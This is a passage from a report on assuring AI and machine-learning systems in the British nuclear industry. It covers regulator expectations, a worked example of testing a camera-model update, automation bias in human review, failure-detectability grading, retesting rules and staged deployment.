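The people involved also mean different things by checking an AI system. On a panel at the Cumbria workshop, a robotics researcher from the University of Birmingham said most researchers compare a tool's answers with those of other algorithms and keep using it if it is very probably accurate. The engineering company Assystem emphasised training staff and checking facts in the output. ONR's representative wanted the level of scrutiny to depend on the consequences of failure. A supplier whose tool passes the researcher's test could still be surprised when a nuclear customer asks what happens in the plant when the tool is wrong.

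The best record of the regulators' side of the discussion is the paper by Abeywickrama and colleagues on the September 2024 robotics workshop in Manchester. It reports the discussion anonymously and does not give the number of participants, so it shows what regulators may ask for but not how widely they agree. Besides technical evidence, the discussion covered accountability, the changing role of people and off-the-shelf parts. For example, a developer who buys a standard navigation package for a prototype may later find that nobody can supply the assurance evidence for it.

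### Who does what

The table shows a typical division of the work. One organisation may do several of these jobs.

| Role | Main job | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and tests it on labelled data | What happens in the plant when the model is wrong |
| System integrator | Connects the model to the plant and tests the whole chain | What the training data left out |
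| Safety-case author | Links the evidence to the claims and records the assumptions | Whether the test results are as good as they look |
| Independent assessor | Looks for faults in the evidence and the argument | How staff really use the system |
| Dutyholder | Decides whether to use the system and controls it in service | Details that the supplier keeps secret |
| Regulator | Judges whether the dutyholder has made its case | Faults that the dutyholder has not found |

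The firms behind the weld models are developing them in-house, so the developer and the dutyholder are the same company. This avoids disputes over trade secrets, but makes it more important that the assessor does not answer to the project's manager. ONR expects oversight to draw on several sources, including self-assessment, independent oversight within the company, external assessment and peer review.

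### One model update, from supplier to plant

In the shielded cell example, suppose the site has bought new white suits and the supplier offers version 2 of the camera model, which was trained on pictures of people wearing them.

The **developer** reports that version 2 recognises more people on average without raising more false alarms. It should also report what data it added, what else it changed and which conditions it did not test. Others could not learn these details from a release note that read only "improved accuracy".

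The **integrator** installs version 2 on a copy of the cell's computer and finds that it takes twice as long to process an image. The camera now checks five images instead of ten before the lock can release the source. This hardly matters for someone lying still, but the camera may miss someone who walks out from behind a cabinet near the end of the check.

The **safety-case author** works out which claims the update affects. ONR says that not every change needs complete revalidation, and that firms should define a proportionate way to assess each change's impact. A change to how the software stores logs might need only a few checks. Here the supplier has retrained the model, so the author asks for all 36 combinations again. The claim that the camera can withhold permission but never grant it still holds, because it depends on the wiring.

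The operator has kept the images from its original 4,644 trials, so it can run version 2 on them without calling back the volunteers.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People missed in all 4,644 trials | 93 | 60 |
| Overall recognition rate | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Misses in the worst combination, of 129 | 7 | 15 |

Version 2 is better on average but fails on people in the old blue suits when they are lying down, partly hidden and lit by emergency lighting. The original images do not include the new white suits, so the operator also has to stage new trials with those.

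The independent assessor checks that the operator never sent its test images to the supplier, since sharing them would make the comparison worthless. The assessor also checks that nobody changed the limit of seven misses after seeing the results.

The **dutyholder** then decides. It could keep version 1 and ban the white suits from the cell, or accept version 2 after withdrawing the blue suits and restoring the ten images with a faster computer. It could also send version 2 back. Whatever it chooses, it should keep a working copy of version 1 and record which version is installed.

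The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) may not need to approve a modification individually. Licence condition 22 requires British nuclear licensees to control modifications and classify them by their importance to safety, and ONR can require its consent before a modification goes ahead. For a minor update, inspectors might only check later whether the operator followed its own procedure.

This update would have looked like a simple improvement if the operator had not had stored images and a limit for each combination. ONR says supply contracts need to provide for secure, traceable updates. For a frozen model, the contract should also prohibit the supplier from installing anything automatically.

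### The intelligent customer

An intelligent customer is a dutyholder that can specify, understand and judge what its contractors supply. A licensee has a duty to be one, and hiring a respected supplier and filing its report does not meet that duty. ONR says licensees should develop the internal capability to assess AI systems, including how they fail, and that the nuclear sector currently has limited skills in this area. A licensee needs more of these skills when safety relies more heavily on the AI.

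Someone at the site should be able to ask for the cell camera's results in the worst combination of conditions, and notice if the supplier gives only the average. That person also has to know that staff sometimes wear the old suits. A data scientist may not know this, and a plant engineer may not realise that it matters, so ONR wants AI expertise combined with detailed knowledge of the application.

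A small site may struggle to employ such people, and an adviser who also works for the supplier would be a poor substitute. UKAEA slides list intelligent-customer and supply-chain capability among RAICo's aims, and several sites could share a team of specialists. Each site would still need somebody who can explain the plant to them and challenge their advice.

Suppliers often regard their training data and methods as intellectual property. The operator can still test the model as a black box, but this does not reveal, for example, that all the training images came from one brightly lit room. An assessor could inspect the data under a confidentiality agreement and report on its coverage without copying it. The operator has far more power to negotiate this access before it signs the contract than after. If the supplier refuses, the operator can add another layer of protection so that it relies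 less on the model, or buy a different product.

**Liability.** A contract can make a supplier pay for a mistake, but the dutyholder remains legally accountable for safety. The payment may also not cover the operator's loss. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at the camera's £50,000 price, and a faulty update closes the cell for a month at a cost of £2 million, the operator bears almost all the loss. The supplier may reasonably refuse unlimited liability for a cheap product, so before relying on the model, the operator needs to decide how much of the risk it can carry.

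**Data provenance** is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Suppose a supplier tests a model on 1,000 images, 300 of which were accidentally also in the training set. If the model gets all 300 right and 90 per cent of the rest, it scores 93 per cent, although its true rate on new images is 90 per cent. A record of when and where each image was taken would let an assessor find the overlap. ONR wants rigorous provenance for third-party models and software as well as data, because an attacker could tamper with any of them.

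**Security.** Norway's Institute for Energy Technology attacked Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, to see how it would cope on a decommissioning site. According to OECD NEA, the robot failed against attackers who posed as a trusted device or disrupted its network connection. The institute reported the weaknesses to the manufacturer, whose customer service replied quickly, but more than two years later technical support had not provided a fix. Boston Dynamics maintained that one of the recommended protections worked and attributed its failure in the tests to a software bug, but it was unclear whether the company had fixed the bug.

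The researchers also trained a model to recognise attacks on the robot. It detected 39 out of 40 attacks, but only four out of ten attempts to block the robot's path. An operator could use such a detector as an extra warning, but it would be better to also keep the robot on an isolated network. The case also shows why contracts should set deadlines for security fixes. At Sellafield, working with suppliers new to the nuclear industry has been one of the biggest challenges, because they may not expect the rigour and legal responsibilities involved.

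Security fixes can conflict with the practice of freezing a model. If the supplier delivers an urgent fix and a retrained model together, the operator must either leave a known weakness unfixed or install a model it has not tested. The contract could require the supplier to deliver security fixes separately from model updates.

### What human review requires of staff

Many proposals in the nuclear industry rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes. That person needs to know how the system fails, stay attentive even when it is usually right, and remain able to do the task without it.

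ONR says operators would benefit from understanding how an AI system works, what it is for and where its limits are. For a radiographer who uses a model to inspect welds, general training on neural networks would help less than seeing 20 films that the model got wrong. If the model tends to miss lack of fusion near the edge of the film, the radiographer can look there. Staff need new examples after each update because the new version may make different mistakes.

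A warning may not be enough, because people can follow a wrong suggestion even on a task they know well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent.

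A weld radiographer could record a verdict before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI from influencing the first reading but gives up much of the time saved. A firm might require it only for the most important welds.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them to events but occasionally failed to. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had the same gauges but no aid. Trained operators may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a person watching the same instruments as an automated aid provides an independent layer of protection.

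Rare faults are also easier to miss. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Defects were even rarer in the earlier weld example, where only two of the 933 cleared films had one. If that rarity lowered the radiographer's detection rate from the assumed 90 per cent to 70 per cent, re-reading a tenth of the cleared films would find an average of 0.14 missed defects instead of 0.18.

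ONR also mentions fatigue and the difficulty of handing over control in an emergency. Shorter shifts may reduce fatigue. The person taking over needs enough time to understand the situation, so the designers should measure how long this takes with staff who were not expecting a handover.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant type in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The study was not a randomised experiment, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from about 1.5 to 10.5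 percentage points.

The weld proposal could sharply reduce radiographers' practice at finding defects. A radiographer who reads 1,000 films sees 20 with actionable defects, while one who reviews a random tenth of the AI's decisions sees about two. Adding films with known defects to the daily work would restore some of the practice, keep defects from becoming so rare that radiographers stop expecting them, and show whether radiographers can still find them. The site could also have staff do the whole job without AI on some days to prepare them for an AI breakdown.

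New recruits may never acquire the skill. Assystem built a search tool from 7,000 engineering documents to help fill the gap between senior engineers leaving and junior ones arriving, and to reduce the time senior staff spend training recruits. The tool could be useful for finding documents, but a recruit who asks it instead of a senior engineer may not hear why the plant rejected an apparently good design 20 years ago.

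The Nuclear Institute, the professional body for the British industry, has proposed a response to these shortages. Its *UK Nuclear Sector AI Strategy* calls for a skills framework that would include specialist AI assurance engineers, professional accreditation and a joint working group with regulators. It also proposes ways for staff to report cases where the AI's output conflicts with their own judgement. The group behind the strategy says it reaches more than 130 organisations, but these proposals do not describe what firms do now.

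Under the same strategy, proportionally fewer people would work on safety cases and safety management, and AI would do more of the work. Firms would then need people with enough experience to judge the AI's output, but would have fewer of the jobs in which people gain that experience. Before reducing its staff, a firm that follows this plan should decide how many engineers it needs who can write and challenge a safety case without AI, and give them regular practice.

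## What the cases share and where general frameworks fall short

Staff can correct an AI system's mistake only if something draws their attention to it. The applications in this table differ widely in whether anything would do so, and in how much safety depends on the AI being right. The autonomy column uses four levels from Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026): the AI informs people, advises them, has limited control, or is fully autonomous. Adelard has not graded these applications.

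| Application | Status | Autonomy | If the AI fails | Would anyone notice? | What carries the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weld radiographs | In development; mock case only | Limited control: selects films for a person to read | A defect stays in the weld and may cause a leak | False alarm: yes, if a radiographer checks it. Missed defect: probably not | Largely the models' detection rate |
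| Inspecting reactor lids | In service at Ringhals | Limited control: selects data for analysts | A crack goes unreported | Missed crack: probably not before the next inspection | Qualification trials of a frozen model, and the analysts |
| Measuring sludge | Proposed; no training data | Advises | A skip is too full or half empty | Sometimes, if staff can see the level | Staff, who decide how far to fill |
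| Sorting waste | In development | Limited control: picks out items | Intermediate-level waste goes out as low-level | Wrong pick: yes. Missed item: only if a detector checks the rest | A gamma detector, for the items it scans |
| Robots in ponds, stores and gloveboxes | Mostly hypothetical or in laboratories | Limited control to full autonomy | Collision or release of radioactive material | Collision: yes. Missed inspection: probably not | Guards, conventional monitors or strong containment |
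| Predicting plasma disruptions | On research machines | Limited control: can trigger a shutdown | Damage to the machine | Missed disruption: yes, but too late | For public safety, the vessel and building |
| Monitoring a reactor's sensors | Hypothetical exercise | Informs or advises | A fault has longer to grow | False alert: after checks. Missed fault: not through the AI | Existing alarms and inspections |
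| Searching plant records | In service in the United States | Informs | Staff follow wrong or outdated instructions | Invented fact: yes, if staff check the source. Omission: probably not | Staff, and separation from plant equipment |
| Driverless taxis | In service | Full autonomy | Injury or death | Crash: yes. Gradual decline: slowly | Tests of the driving system and its road record |
| Helping a pilot find the runway | Illustration; binding rules still in draft | Advises | Loss of the aircraft | Only if the pilot or another instrument disagrees | The pilot and other instruments |

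### Failures that nobody notices

Adelard grades the risk of using an AI component by how much its failure would affect safety functions and how easy the failure would be to detect. A higher grade means the component and its monitors have to be more trustworthy.

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

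A failure counts as detectable if a conventional monitor or a human supervisor would probably notice it when it happens or soon after. It counts as undetectable if finding it takes in-depth analysis, or if the output is wrong but plausible. Undetectable failures may stay hidden until they start to impair other plant systems.

One AI system can belong in both rows. The radiographer who checks the film will probably notice if the weld models flag a sound weld, but perhaps nobody will look at the film again if they clear a defective one. The owner therefore has to grade each kind of failure separately and plan for the worst grade.

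The grade can also change without any change to the model. In the waste-sorting example, a missed radioactive spring is undetectable if the gamma detector scans only the items the model picks out, but detectable if the detector scans everything.

The table is less useful for systems that act quickly. Everyone in a fusion laboratory notices a disruption that the model failed to predict, but by then the damage is done. The owner of such a system needs to know whether anyone would notice a failure in time to prevent harm.

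The table also leaves out how often failures occur. A model that misses one defect in 10 gets the same grade as one that misses one in 1,000. Adelard omitted frequency because it may be hard to determine for AI, particularly for inputs unlike the training data, and because it can change when developers retrain the model.

A firm that puts its system in the "no effect" column must show that the AI cannot interfere with safety functions. Frequent false alarms could violate this condition because they can strain other plant systems and the people who run them.

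### Where the safety claim rests

In its other report for ONR, Adelard set out three claims that could justify using an AI component. The system may tolerate the AI's failures, as when a robot works inside a containment it cannot break. Other components or people may prevent those failures from causing harm, as the whiskers do on the pond robot. Or the AI may remove more risk than it adds, for example by taking over work that exposes people to radiation.

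The first two claims rest mainly on what surrounds the AI, and they fit most of the nuclear applications. They fit lid inspection, weld reading and driverless taxis less well. At Ringhals, people may not look at data the model does not flag, so the inspection depends on the model flagging every crack. A driverless taxi has no simple device that can find every pedestrian the software misses.

The cases differ in whether something simple can detect a dangerous output. A distance sensor can detect when a robot is too close to a wall, and a gamma detector can detect when an item is too radioactive. Sometimes a calculation is enough. If an AI generates 1,000 layouts for radiation shielding, 999 of them can be useless, provided that conventional software can identify the good one. No comparable calculation exists for a weld film, and if one did, the firm could use it instead of the AI.

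Safe limits are also not enough to justify the AI. Suppose an AI adjusts a cooling valve, and a mechanical stop keeps the valve between 40 and 60 per cent open, where every position is safe. A random number generator would be just as safe, as Adelard point out about bounded outputs in general. To meet ALARP, the operator must show that the AI controls the valve better than a conventional controller would. So evidence about the AI still matters, though it may only need to support a modest claim.

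### Principles without claims and evidence

Many organisations have published principles for AI. Adelard sort them into nine groups, including security, transparency, fairness and human oversight, and find very little discussion of how to apply them to a particular system. They want researchers to turn each principle into claims, divide these into smaller claims, and identify the evidence for each.

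For example, the proposal for the weld models nominally satisfies the principle of human oversight because a radiographer reviews some of the AI's decisions. The table breaks this principle into parts and applies them to a defective film that the AI has cleared, assuming the radiographer re-reads a tenth of the cleared films.

| Claim | Evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The radiographer sees the film | Records of which films people read | False for nine in ten cleared films |
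| The radiographer recognises the defect without help from the AI | Results on films with known defects | Not yet known, and may worsen with lack of practice |
| The radiographer has time to look properly | Timed trials at a normal workload | Depends on staffing |
| The radiographer can overrule the AI | Written authority and a log of disagreements | Easy to arrange |

A reviewer can see at once that the first claim fails, which the phrase "human oversight" conceals.

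Principles can also conflict, and a list of them does not settle which matters more. Deleting images of workers in the shielded cell after each check might better protect their privacy, but keeping some would help engineers find out whether the model still works.

ONR thinks each application will probably have to define its own evidence framework in the near term, in proportion to the AI's role. This suits the first few projects, but it will be wasteful if every site has to work out separately what human oversight of a weld model requires. Adelard would like the British nuclear industry to agree on one set of principles and develop them into claims that firms can reuse.

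### No accepted probability of failure

An integrity level requires a figure for failure probability, but CNSC, ONR and NRC state that no method exists to quantify this for an AI component.

This may seem odd, because the arithmetic used for the welds gives a number of trials for each integrity level in IEC 61508.

| Integrity level | Must fail less than | Trials without a failure, for 95% confidence |
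|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 demands | 29 |
| 2 | Once in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | Once in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | Once in 10,000 | 29,956 |

However, the result holds only for the mix of inputs in the trials. Suppose that the cell camera misses 1 per cent of people who are standing and 20 per cent of people who are lying down. If one person in 20 in the trials is lying down, the camera misses about 2 per cent overall, which is well within level 1. But the people whom a worker's search overlooks may be lying down more often. If half of them have collapsed behind equipment, the camera misses 10.5 per cent of them and does not reach level 1. More trials with the same mix would estimate the 2 per cent rate more precisely, but would not show how often the camera misses the people whom the search overlooks.

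Adelard explain that a frozen model always produces the same output for the same input, so its failures are not random in principle. In practice, nobody can predict which inputs will cause a failure, so engineers have to treat failures as random. This works only if the trials resemble real use. Adelard conclude that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software.

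The usual approach is to make no numerical claim for the AI and rely on the rest of the architecture for reliability. Suppose a safety function may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the operator could show that the AI fails at most once in ten demands, independently of everything else, adding a conventional device that fails once in 100 would meet the target. Without a number for the AI, the conventional device must meet the target alone. The operator then has to pay for a better device and needs a reason other than reliability to install the AI.

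This solution is not available when the AI does something no conventional device can do. Inspection engineers avoid the problem by claiming only a detection rate for specified types and sizes of flaw, in specified materials, with a specified procedure. A trial can support that claim, which is much narrower than a failure probability for every weld the model might see.

### No threshold for enough data

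The practitioners who met in York wanted to know how much data is enough, and none of the general frameworks gives a figure. A universal figure probably cannot exist, because the amount needed depends on how the conditions of use may change.

Adelard describe a trade-off between accuracy now and accuracy later. Concentrating the training data on the most common conditions may give better results at first but makes the model more sensitive to change. Suppose a developer can collect only 10,000 images of people in the cell. If everyone in them wears a white suit, the model recognises 97 per cent of people in white but only 70 per cent of people in other colours. If the images cover all colours equally, it recognises 94 per cent of people whatever they wear.

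The specialised model is better on average until more than one worker in nine wears a suit of another colour, when the general model becomes better. Both developers used 10,000 images, so the operator cannot choose between the models by the number of images. The cell's requirement also applies to the worst combination of conditions, so the specialised model would fail it unless the site banned suits of other colours.

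Restricting the use in this way is often the easiest response. Adelard suggests installing lights and monitoring them so that the AI always has enough light. In the cell, the camera would then no longer have to handle emergency lighting, which would cut the combinations of conditions from 36 to 18 and the minimum number of trials from 1,044 to 522. A conventional light sensor would keep the source locked if the lamps failed.

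Weld inspectors have less freedom to do this, because they cannot tell a welder which defects to make. A firm that expects to have too few defect images can instead give the AI a less demanding role when first defining the system.

### No rule for retesting after a change

Retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input, so Adelard expect much more extensive retesting than for conventional software, and in some cases a new hazard analysis.

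ONR wants changes to be assessed proportionately and suggests looking at their effects on the system's inputs, data quality, model behaviour and later safety functions. There appears to be no agreed framework for this yet. A framework for the shielded cell might look like this.

| Change | What it affects | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| New format for the log files | Probably nothing that matters to safety | Confirm that the answers to all stored images are identical |
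| Retrained model | The model's behaviour on every image | Repeat all trials on stored images and add any new conditions |
| New type of camera | The model's inputs | Collect new images for every combination, since the old camera took the stored ones |
| No search by a worker | How much safety depends on the model | Set a stricter requirement and write a new safety case |

The last change is the most serious, but a rule that covered only software changes would miss it, because the AI itself is unchanged. A camera that finds nine in ten of the people a search missed may be useful as a second check, but it would be very poor as the only one.

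Retesting can also take too much time. Staging a full set of 4,644 trials in the cell takes 232 hours, so repeating it every month for a new camera or new set of conditions would take almost 2,800 hours a year, more than one person's full-time work. Testing a new model on stored images is much faster, but the images become weaker evidence with repeated use. If ten successive versions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will.

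A site can reduce both problems by freezing the model and grouping non-urgent updates into one release a year. It can also design the system so that some claims never depend on the model, as with the camera's wiring.

For now, the dutyholder has to write and defend its own rule, preferably before it faces pressure to install a supplier's update.

### Little help with rare events

General frameworks encourage developers to include difficult cases in their tests, but give little help when there are few recorded examples. This affects reactor monitoring and disruption prediction most, because operators try hard to prevent the events that matter.

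Models also tend to perform worst during rare events. Adelard expect a model to behave surprisingly more often on inputs that are poorly represented in the data, such as those produced when other components fail. A monitoring model may therefore work well for years and then mislead staff during the first serious fault, when several sensors give strange readings at once.

Operating experience is good for finding common mistakes, but learning about rare ones this way is slow. If a certain fault occurs once in 50 years at each plant, 20 similar plants that pool their records for ten years can expect four examples. Even if the model detected all four, the operators could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that it detects at least 47 per cent of such faults, because a model with that detection rate has a 5 per cent chance of detecting all four.

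The plants could add simulated faults, but realistic signals can be hard to simulate, as the disruption predictors show. A more dependable approach is to use the AI for common problems such as wear, where the records are good, and leave rare and dangerous faults to conventional alarms and protection systems. The plants would then give up the chance that an AI might recognise a serious accident earlier than the existing alarms.

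### What the British framework can accommodate

ONR concluded from the latest sandbox, though not as a formal position, that Britain's goal-setting framework suits AI and can accommodate it better than a system of detailed rules, which take time to write. An earlier review for the Environment Agency found no significant problem with the agency's permit conditions for radioactive substances, although some of the agency's principles might need small changes for clarity.

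The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The sandbox considered only narrow machine learning in two areas of work, and ONR say that in some of the proposals the AI played no significant role in the overall process. NRC staff also found their more rule-based framework generally sufficient for AI, which suggests that the countries may differ less than ONR's comparison implies. A framework can accommodate AI simply by not forbidding it, and still leave the operator to decide how much data and retesting are enough.

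Adelard are more doubtful about uses where failure would have serious consequences. In the route map, they say that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications, or may be acceptable only under restrictions that remove its advantage over conventional equipment. ONR likewise report that the research they commissioned could not identify suitable ways to assure AI where failure has significant consequences. But they now see signs that good design of the surrounding system may make an adequate safety case possible in some applications.

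These positions are compatible if the surrounding system removes the consequences of a neural network's failure. If a network in a reactor protection system can only request an earlier shutdown, and a conventional system still shuts the reactor down at the normal limit, the network cannot prevent the protection system from working. Nobody has shown how to justify a network that replaces the conventional system.

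### Four stages of deployment

Adelard propose that the industry start with simple, less critical systems and use the experience to prepare for harder ones.

| Stage | Adelard's examples | What the operator mainly has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | Predicting maintenance; drawing attention to alarms; a chat assistant for operators or designers | AI failures do not interfere with safety functions |
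| Safety-related, with failures that the wider system can contain | AI with hard limits on its outputs; an AI trip with a conventional system or person as backup | Monitors and guards reliably prevent harm |
| Safety-related, with failures that are hard to monitor | An autonomous system with a safe state, whose decisions a simpler model checks | The remaining consequences are low enough to tolerate |
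| Safety-critical, under tight constraints | None named; one possible restriction is a ban on full autonomy without effective human supervision | Using AI reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable despite its failures |

Adelard recommends research on all four stages at once, because the stages share problems such as data and human supervision. Its programme allows one to two years to identify gaps, up to five for the first uses in low-integrity roles, and three to ten for more complex uses such as AI in control rooms. These periods overlap and depend on how much the industry wants AI. In March 2026, Adelard judged that the nuclear industry was still early in the first period.

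The weld models are hard to place. They fit the second stage only if another check, such as a separate ultrasonic inspection, finds most of the defects they miss, and the third only if a missed defect would do little harm. The firms could use different arrangements for different welds, with a full human reading where a leak would be most serious.

Experience from an early stage will also transfer only in part. The site can reuse its skills in buying AI, controlling versions and investigating mistakes, but ten thousand good answers from a document assistant are no evidence that a different model can control a valve. ONR likewise expects lessons from one use to speed up the next, though less so if the new use relies more heavily on the AI.

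### Nuclear guidance in preparation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which ONR describe as a broad introduction to current uses, the life cycle of AI systems, data and explainability. A second document, on the safety and security implications of AI, was still in preparation in April 2026, with ONR contributing.

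The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes many of the standards that nuclear engineers use for control systems. CNSC, ONR and NRC list the relevant ones in their 2024 paper, including IEC 61513 for whole systems and IEC 62138 for software in the two less critical safety categories. None of the IEC nuclear standards on their list is specifically about AI. The regulators thought AI-specific nuclear standards were unlikely to be ready soon because the technology is changing so quickly. Adelard warn against premature standards and count poor standards among the possible obstacles to using AI.

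The national regulators are still working on their own approaches. ONR is rewriting its assessment principles, and Adelard recommend that they cover the role of data and how to evaluate it. The NRC is rewriting its AI strategy. If the British, American or Canadian regulator wrote guidance specifically on AI, it would follow its usual process.

Until better guidance exists, the three regulators suggest a gap analysis. An operator that wants an AI assistant to advise staff in a reactor control room would first apply the existing standards for control rooms, displays and software. It would then list what they do not cover, such as fluent, plausible but wrong answers, and find a way to manage each gap. For example, the assistant might have to show the original instrument readings beside its advice, and a conventional program might block any suggestion outside the plant's operating limits.
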